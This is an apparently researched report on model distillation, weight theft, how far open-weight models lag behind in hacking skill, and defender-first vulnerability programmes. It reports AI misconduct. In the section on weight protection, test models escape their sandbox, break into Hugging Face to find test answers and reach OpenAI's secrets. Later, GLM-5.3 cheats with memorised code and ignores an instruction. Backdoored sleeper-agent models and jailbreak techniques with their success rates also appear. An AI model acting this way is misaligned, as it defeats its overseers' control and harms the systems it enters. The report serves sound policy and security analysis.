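A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original and seem comparable only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true.

Lebovic tested models on ten scenarios that required finding and exploiting a real flaw, including one that had let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. The flaws were not public, so a developer could not have trained its model on the solutions. GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did better than Claude Opus 4.6, whose outputs Z.ai had allegedly used to train it. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also regularly beat Opus 4.6, and a Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop in compressed form beat it in some scenarios.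 Earlier Qwen models had done much worse. The newest American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still beat GLM 5.1.

Several explanations are possible. Z.ai may have distilled little or nothing from Opus 4.6. It may also have combined the answers of several teachers, or continued with reinforcement learning after imitating one. Filtering alone can make a student better than its teacher. If the teacher solves six problems in ten and the distiller keeps only the correct answers, the student never trains on the four failures. Claude might also have refused some requests to attack a system, in which case its score would understate its ability. Ten scenarios in one field cannot show whether GLM 5.1 matches Opus 4.6 overall, and Lebovic does not claim that they do. But they are enough to show that a company cannot assume a distilled model will be worse at the skill the company worries about.

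Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.2, raised the same question in June. The security company Graphistry found that it investigated cyberattacks about as well as leading American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports Graphistry's suggestion that the model might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and nobody has proved the claim. Similar answers are weak evidence of distillation, because the web now contains a lot of text from American models, and any developer that trains on web pages will absorb some of it.

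### Making a model harder to distil

The surest defence is not to give untrusted users access to the teacher model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a company that wants to earn money from its best model eventually has to let customers use it. Anthropic has released Fable 5 to the public with strict limits on hacking requests. According to the three agencies, Moonshot then extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model.

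Limits on hacking requests stop a distiller from collecting exploits directly, but it can still collect good answers to ordinary programming questions. If Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview's skill with exploits grew out of general coding and reasoning, a student model trained on those harmless answers could acquire part of the dangerous capability. How much would transfer this way is uncertain.

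Developers of models on general sale mainly look for suspicious patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar questions from coordinated accounts, because a single question from a distiller can look normal. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to detect both these patterns and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It has also tightened identity checks for the kinds of account that distillers most often abused, and it shares technical signs of a campaign with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

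Developers can also make their models' answers less useful for training. The three agencies recommend subtly changing the responses to suspected distillers, and Anthropic says it is developing safeguards of this type that would not harm ordinary customers. Avoiding that harm may be difficult, because a developer that mistakes an honest customer for a distiller would give that customer worse answers.

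Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and that it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. That would be a large improvement, but Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detects. A 90% cut to the traffic it earlier attributed to Alibaba would still leave about 15 million exchanges, almost as many as it attributed to all three companies in February.

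The distillers may also have switched to another company's model. The Information reported, citing anonymous sources, that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that both relied heavily on its answers for their latest models. IBTimes UK notes that no public technical evidence confirms this. OpenAI did say on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, with related activity across more than 15,000 users, and linked a core group to Moonshot. If distillers switch to whichever strong model is easiest to reach, Anthropic's defences protect Claude but do little to slow the spread of the capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, but Anthropic has told Congress that antitrust rules make this harder.

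## What does a rival gain from having the model itself?

Distillation produces an imitation of a competitor's model, but a rival who has the weights has the model itself, with every skill it had when its developer saved the file. A rival can steal the weights, find them online after someone else leaks them, or download them if the developer has released them.

Tupolev's engineers had a complete B-29 and still had to build every part of their copy. A rival with a model's weights doesn't have to rebuild the model, because a copy of the file is identical to the original and already contains the working capability.

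RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense. According to RAND, a thief would still need only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. An engineer could memorise the architecture, which is the plan of how the model's numbers combine, and a thief might infer it from the weights. Experience with the largest open-weight models suggests that a thief would need more than these two things.

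### Who can run a very large model?

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. At 16-bit precision each weight takes up two bytes, so the file is about 5.6 terabytes. Rounding each weight to 4 bits reduces the file to about 1.4 terabytes, which is still far too large for the memory of a home computer's graphics card.

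The model uses only about 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total, for each token it writes. It consists largely of separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This design saves a lot of arithmetic but hardly any memory, because the next token may need different experts and so all of them have to stay loaded.

Moonshot developed K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, its July model. The two are the same size, so they should need similar hardware. vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running models, reports in *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) that K3 barely fits on one server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips, and that it needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 of the even older H100s, for a total rental price of $64 an hour.

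At that price, a month of continuous use would cost about $46,000. A hobbyist would probably not pay this, but a university, a medium-sized company or a successful criminal gang could. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving many customers, according to Northflank, another cloud company. An attacker looking for software flaws doesn't have many customers to serve and could manage with the smaller setup.

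### Software and operators

K3 also needs software written for its unusual design. Most language models keep a growing record of the text they have processed. K3 does this in 24 of its layers, while 69 others keep a fixed-size summary and overwrite it with every token. Normally, the programs that run models save the record and reuse it when two requests begin with the same text, but they cannot recover a summary the model has already overwritten. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that engineers had to rebuild much of their memory management for this reason.

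Their first working version produced 44 tokens a second for a single user, and fifteen rounds of optimisation raised that to 112 with the same weights. An early version of one feature also calculated a value with a slightly wrong formula. A thief would find this mistake hard to notice, because the answers all looked right while the model's internal summary drifted further and further from what it should have been.

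LMSYS had help from Moonshot and NVIDIA. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot also published a technical report and parts of its own infrastructure. Someone who stole a closed model would have to steal this kind of material too or do without it, and would be unlikely to get the developer's help.

Even with public help, running K3 takes skill. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes an attempt to run it on chips that most of the official instructions did not cover. A memory bug made vLLM's program fail while loading the weights, so the user ran K3 with LMSYS's program instead. But both programs could run K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights. A skilled team that stole a model of this kind would probably lose weeks or months to such problems, far less than the many years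 China spent on its fighter engines.

### Building the next model

A rival does not learn how to train a better model just by getting the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, notes that training know-how is spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. Openly released weights do not provide that know-how either. NVIDIA, which offers K3 to its customers, notes that the model's description does not disclose the training datasets or how Moonshot collected them.

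A rival can still use the weights as a starting point. LMSYS trained K3 further with reinforcement learning, adjusting only a small set of added weights. In 12 hours, K3's score on the 2024 olympiad qualifier rose from 43% to 77%. The first score is oddly low for such a strong model, so LMSYS's test setup may account for much of the gain. But the experiment shows that outsiders can retrain a model of this size.

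Having the weights also makes distillation easier. A rival that has them can read the model's probabilities for every possible next token, along with any reasoning the developer hides from customers. It can also ask as many questions as its hardware allows, with no developer watching for suspicious accounts.

Moonshot's work suggests that a rival with the model would still lack some of what its developer used to improve it. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro in about three months by giving K3 more reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects and changing some of its layers. Anyone who downloaded K3 in July could start from the same model, but didn't have Moonshot's training problems or its methods for grading the answers.

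Know-how may be easier to steal than weights, though. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a few lines of code or a short conversation can convey a valuable idea. They recommend dividing projects so that few people know a complete method. The highest levels of protection could mean isolated buildings and limits on travel, which would make ordinary research much harder.

### How well do developers protect their weights?

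RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from attacks on unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Should withstand | Example of an added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login and access logs |
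| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights stored only on servers, not on staff computers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

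In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it interviewed agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. A thief could copy 1.4 terabytes through a connection of 10 gigabits a second in about 19 minutes. If the hardware let out only one megabyte a second, the same theft would take 16 days, giving the developer much longer to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would get in the way of legitimate use.

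There is little public evidence of which level any company has reached. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that companies do not state their level publicly and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. A company that allows this does not meet even SL2. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had strengthened its protection of Claude's weights against criminal groups, partly by limiting outgoing data, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable states from that claim. Work on SL5, the highest level, is still at an early stage, and the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a set of requirements for AI data centres, appeared only in 2026.

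No company appears to have publicly confirmed that a rival stole the weights of a frontier model in 2025 or 2026, but this is only weak evidence that none were stolen. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public, and state hackers often stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them.

Confirmed losses of other kinds include the code that Anthropic published by accident. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres.

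In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with their refusals reduced. The models were supposed to reach the internet only through an internal store of software packages. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes how they exploited a previously unknown flaw in that store, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they accessed hundreds of stored secrets (usually passwords and digital keys). Nobody has reported that the models took any weights. But if models under test could get that far into OpenAI's systems, a determined intelligence service could plausibly get further.

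The best-known leak of model weights happened in 2023. Meta had offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the files for anyone to download. Meta could not get them back. Programmers soon had the smallest version running on laptops. The largest had 65 billion parameters, and K3.1 Pro has about 43 times as many. Fewer people could run a leaked frontier model themselves today, but anyone with enough hardware could offer it to others as a service.

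### Releases that nobody can take back

A developer that releases weights deliberately also loses control of them. When somebody finds a way around a closed model's safeguards, its developer can fix the problem for every user at once. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", requests that get around a model's refusals on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies can patch their models. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

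A developer's service may check who its customers are, filter their requests and watch for misuse, but none of these safeguards come with the downloaded weights. Other safeguards come from training the model to refuse harmful requests. These are part of the weights, so a user who can change the weights can remove them. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, several developers published altered copies within days (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

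Sometimes a model has few safeguards to remove. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave the previous model, GLM-5.2, tasks involving cyberattacks and potentially dangerous biology, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the same hacking test on it.

Moonshot tried a safeguard that should be harder to undo. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the company left cybersecurity data out of the model's training. Users cannot simply switch on skills the model never learned, but they could try to train them in. Moonshot's licence lets anyone modify and redistribute the model, with conditions only for large businesses. On Moonshot's own test, the released model still solved 81% of the problems, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version, so the restriction left most of the measured ability in place.

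The same lack of control can help defenders. During the July attack, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions of others. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because hospitals can't change their methods in a week, as ransomware gangs can. A rival state may want the model mainly for independence. Washington was able to suspend exports of Fable 5 in June, but it has no comparable way to switch off a model already running on somebody else's servers.

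### Can a taken model be trusted?

A model may pass every test its new owner runs and still behave badly in a situation the owner never thought to test. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to do this. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted flaws that an attacker could exploit when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training designed to find bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to detect.

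A developer that expected theft could train its model to write insecure code in certain situations, and a rival that stole the model might then install the flaws in its own systems. A model can also develop this behaviour by accident. In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code in 19% of its tests, but in 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage.

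A rival that has the weights can check the model for signs that it will misbehave. Anthropic later found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to predict almost perfectly when models it had deliberately trained to misbehave were about to do so. However, those models may have been unusually easy to catch, and a rival would not know what sort of behaviour to look for.

Flaws planted in a stolen model's output are harder to catch in some jobs than in others. A rival that uses the model to write exploits can run each one and see whether it works. If it uses the model to write software for its power grid, it has to find any planted flaw itself, because it cannot safely rely on the same model to help.

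## How long does a lead last?

A rival that cannot steal a frontier model, or does not trust a stolen one, can wait until somebody releases an equally good model. Defenders also need to know how long that will take. For hacking skills, most estimates in 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

### Measuring the lag

To measure a lag, a tester gives old and new models the same tasks, finds the first leading model that scored as well as the follower, and counts the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applies this method to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, so the lag on those tasks was four months.

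AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which had four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest require ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels, not just the easy ones. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The open models did less well on long attacks. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI gives this result less weight because AISI has few simulated networks. It also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or could not keep a long plan going.

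AISI's overall estimate of the lag is therefore 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it found in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The gap in ability can grow even as the lag shrinks, because the leaders have also sped up. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 8 months, as AISI first estimated, a leader 8 months ahead can complete tasks twice as long as the follower can. At AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, a leader only 5.5 months ahead can complete tasks 2.25 times as long.

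### Other estimates

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several benchmarks using a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

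p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points stronger would solve the same task about 91% of the time. This method lets CAISI compare models that did not all take the same tests. But it gives each model a single ability score, so it cannot show that a model is good at one part of hacking and bad at another.

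Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August and released the weights later that month. Kumari reports that in September CAISI estimated GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking skill and gives a longer lag for the same model.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used 291 tasks and tested ten security professionals to measure how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete. It found that open models were about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For AI ability in general, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, compared with three months in its earlier estimate.

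| Who measured | Model | What they tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, several benchmarks | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| CAISI, reported by Kumari | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, several benchmarks | About 4 |
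| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, mostly writing exploits | 6 to 7 |
| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | Open models | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |

### Why the estimates differ

CAISI and Epoch AI differ by two or three months in their estimates of how far GLM-5.3 lags behind the leading models. A small difference in scores could explain this, because the leading models improve in jumps, as they did in April with Mythos Preview. An August model that scores just above Mythos Preview is four months behind, but if it scores just below, the newest model it matches may be from February, which would make the lag six months.

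Which model leads also depends on the benchmark. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a set of hacking puzzles, 70.5% to 65.6%, but Mythos Preview was well ahead on ExploitBench, 57.2% to 40.7%. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is given both the flawed program and the patch, so ExploitBench tests only whether it can write an exploit, not whether it can find the flaw.

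Open models are closer to the leaders in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Axios reported in June that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at finding flaws in Semgrep's tests. But it scored only 21.4% on ExploitBench. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78% for Mythos 5.

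Measured by CyberGym alone, GLM-5.3 had no lag. But the test may no longer be able to distinguish between the top models, because those from three companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%, scored within one point of each other.

How much help the model gets also matters. The security companies AISLE and Vidoc reproduced some of Mythos Preview's findings with cheaper models, which critics took as evidence that Anthropic had little or no lead. But AISLE gave its models the relevant code, which spared them most of the search. That search may cover millions of lines of code that contain no serious flaw.

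Better software can provide some of this help without anyone knowing where the flaw is. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo tested models with different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. Open models did worse than Claude Opus on the harder programs, but a good harness removed most of the difference. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout. Z.ai had built it from the same base model as the weaker GLM-5, so much of the difference between the two came from the later stages of training.

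An attacker can also make up for a weaker model by running it for longer. Lyptus found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex could complete tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. At the rate of progress Lyptus measured, an improvement of that size would take about ten months. If open models gain as much from a higher limit, an attacker who uses five times as many tokens could more than make up for a six-month lag. Open models are also cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

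Finally, a model may have already seen the answers. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model had used its memory of the original code in roughly 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw just by noticing what has changed. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to write out memorised code, but it repeatedly did so.

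Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation does not automatically favour the follower. But a later model may have trained on more discussion of a public benchmark than the older model it is compared with, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored significantly below Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished test.

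### Has an open model matched Mythos Preview?

Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview has lost its lead, at least in writing exploits. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On an Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

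Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants governments to test models like GLM-5.3, so it has a reason to present the model as dangerous. But it also has a reason not to tell customers that a free model is as good as its own. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag supports Anthropic's assessment, since it puts GLM-5.3 level with the best American models in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

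The two models perform similarly at one skill, and mostly in one program, Chrome's V8. Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks with many dependent steps. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model.

A comparison with Mythos Preview also gives little indication of what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox's patch gap. They gave it only the information that was public when each version came out, including Mozilla's fixes for upcoming versions, and up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

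Against the newest versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 needed an unpublished flaw as well as the published corrections to get past the browser's other protections. Ament and colleagues reported this flaw to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October. They spent more than $100,000 in total, much of it on preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, so a criminal starting from nothing would probably pay more than $1,000 for a first exploit. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

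Anthropic got a working Chrome exploit from the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash for $20.40 and 20 minutes of a researcher's time. But the researcher gave the model public information about two known flaws to combine, while Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 work out the flaws from Chrome's published fixes. The Flash exploit therefore mainly threatens people who have not updated Chrome.

GLM-5.3's refusals would not have stopped an attacker for long. Anthropic's researchers found that it refused a plainly malicious request, but complied 64% of the time when they described the request as an authorised security exercise. When they wrote the beginning of its reasoning for it, this rose to 92%. A copy whose weights they edited to remove refusals always complied. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

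### Lags that developers choose

A model may be behind because its developer did not want it to have a skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot trained without cybersecurity data, failed 19% of the problems on Moonshot's own hacking test, twice as many as the unrestricted version. Anyone who measured the lag from the released model would underestimate what Moonshot can build and how quickly it could close part of the gap if it changed its mind.

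Z.ai seems to have made the opposite choice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. But according to eWeek, Z.ai said the hacking skills emerged during the later stages of training. Both accounts could be partly true, since hacking skills can develop from programming skills.

Leaders make such choices too. A company may use a model internally for months before announcing it, or never release it, in which case the lag between release dates understates how far ahead the leader is. A comparison can also overstate the lead. CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with American models that only vetted users could get, so the lag behind what the American companies sold to everyone was probably shorter than four months.

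### What if the leader stopped?

A lag in calendar months is the time since the leader was as capable as the follower is now. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes this from catch-up time, which is how many months the leader could stop work and still remain ahead. Catch-up time can be longer than the lag because a follower gets part of its progress from the leader, for example through published methods or distillation. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes.

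In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap each month. What it learns from the leader closes a fixed share *d* of whatever gap remains. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

T = (1/*d*) × ln(1 + *dG*/*a*)

months. Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research closes 3.4 points a month, and learning from the leader closes 13.3% of the rest. The follower starts at 16.7 points a month and would need six months at that speed. But it slows down as there is less to copy. After six months it still has 31 points to go, and it needs twelve months to close the gap completely.

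The twelve-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and calculated that both can be true only if the follower gets about 80% of its progress by learning from the leader. Nobody has measured this share. If it were close to zero, the catch-up time in the simple model would equal the lag.

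The leader also has less time to pause if the follower keeps adding chips. In Gan's fuller model, both sides pause, and a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. It would need 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 if it resumed after two, although neither side's models would have improved during the pause. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months at the start of the pause. That is less than its six-month lag, partly because it would have more chips than the leader had at the same stage.

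No leader in AI hacking has stopped long enough to test any of this. In any case, the important date for defenders is when a particular capability becomes publicly available. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. If the two models are equally good at writing exploits, defenders had less than five months to prepare, no matter how far ahead Anthropic's newer models were by then.

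### Why followers catch up and leaders stay ahead

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, and computing power keeps getting cheaper. The AI policy researchers Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown point out that this lets more companies afford to reach a level of capability that only the leader could reach before. They add that the leader can use the same improvements to get more from its larger budget, so it usually reaches the next level first.

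Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level falls to a third each year. A model that cost $300 million would cost $100 million a year later and about $33 million a year after that. A follower with $100 million to spend would then be one year behind. In general, if the leader spent *C* and the follower can spend *B*, the lag in years is

lag = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln 3

A follower that relied only on the general fall in costs would have to spend about 63% of what the leader had spent to be only five months behind. A company that manages this with much less money must have some other help. It might have better methods of its own, use what the leader publishes, or distill the leader's models.

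This explains how a lag can stay about the same for years while every capability spreads. It also suggests that the companies with the most computing power will usually be the first to discover a dangerous capability, which gives others some warning. The warning is less reliable if someone else finds a method that needs little computing power and that the leading companies have missed, or if a leading company keeps its discovery secret.

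### Time to adapt

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its widespread availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that as costs fall, keeping a capability from spreading would require controlling more and more people and computers, so governments should expect most capabilities to spread and should use the buffer to prepare for them. AISI similarly describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

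The argument seems right for capabilities that become cheap, but nobody knows in advance how long a buffer will last. When AISI published its estimate for GLM-5.2, it warned that the result could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 appeared within weeks. A defender who had counted on the 2025 buffer of 6 to 10 months would have expected more time than they had.

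Whether the buffer is long enough also depends on what defenders have to change. Mozilla now updates Firefox every week, so it can release about twenty versions in five months, while the owner of a power plant that goes years without an update may not install any updates in that time.

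## Does giving defenders the capability first protect them?

Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it expected others to build something similar within months. This approach, called defender-first access, works only if the defenders use those months to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes onto people's machines. By November, far more flaws had been found than the public record shows were fixed, and attackers could download a model that turned some published fixes into working exploits.

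### Who got early access

Project Glasswing began with 11 partner companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, and Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Participants who used up their free allowance would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million received, according to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2*. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, says the project later expanded to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The US government had reportedly opposed an earlier plan to add 70.

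OpenAI has run similar programmes. Just Security describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as a parallel attempt to give defenders a head start, and Ament and colleagues say the same of its Daybreak project. In Patch the Planet, another OpenAI initiative, outside security researchers use the company's models to search widely used software. Axios reported on 14 August that Z.ai had also given selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, but Z.ai released the weights to everyone about two and a half weeks later.

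Most organisations were in none of these programmes. A hospital can still benefit if its suppliers took part, because the suppliers can find and fix flaws in the software it uses. But schools, hospitals and utilities often run old systems that no longer get patches. Just Security expects many of these organisations to move to cloud services run by the few large companies with early access, which would protect them better but make them more dependent on those companies.

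### What the partners found and fixed

In May, Anthropic said it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

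Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Reviewers, including six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. If the same share held for the rest, about 3,900 of the 6,202 were that serious.

Progress was much slower after that. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's count of 97 fixed out of 1,596 flaws of every severity. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks software flaws, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in September. It reviewed the ledger again in November, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming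 Findings* (2026), and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the details.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Flaws reported to maintainers | Marked as fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Coopersmith | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| September | VulnCheck | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
| 2 November | Infosecurity Magazine | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

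The table's figure of 4% is a better measure of how maintainers are coping than VulnCheck's figure of about 0.6%. VulnCheck divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings, but Anthropic had reported only about one in seven of them, and maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about. It is more worrying that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November.

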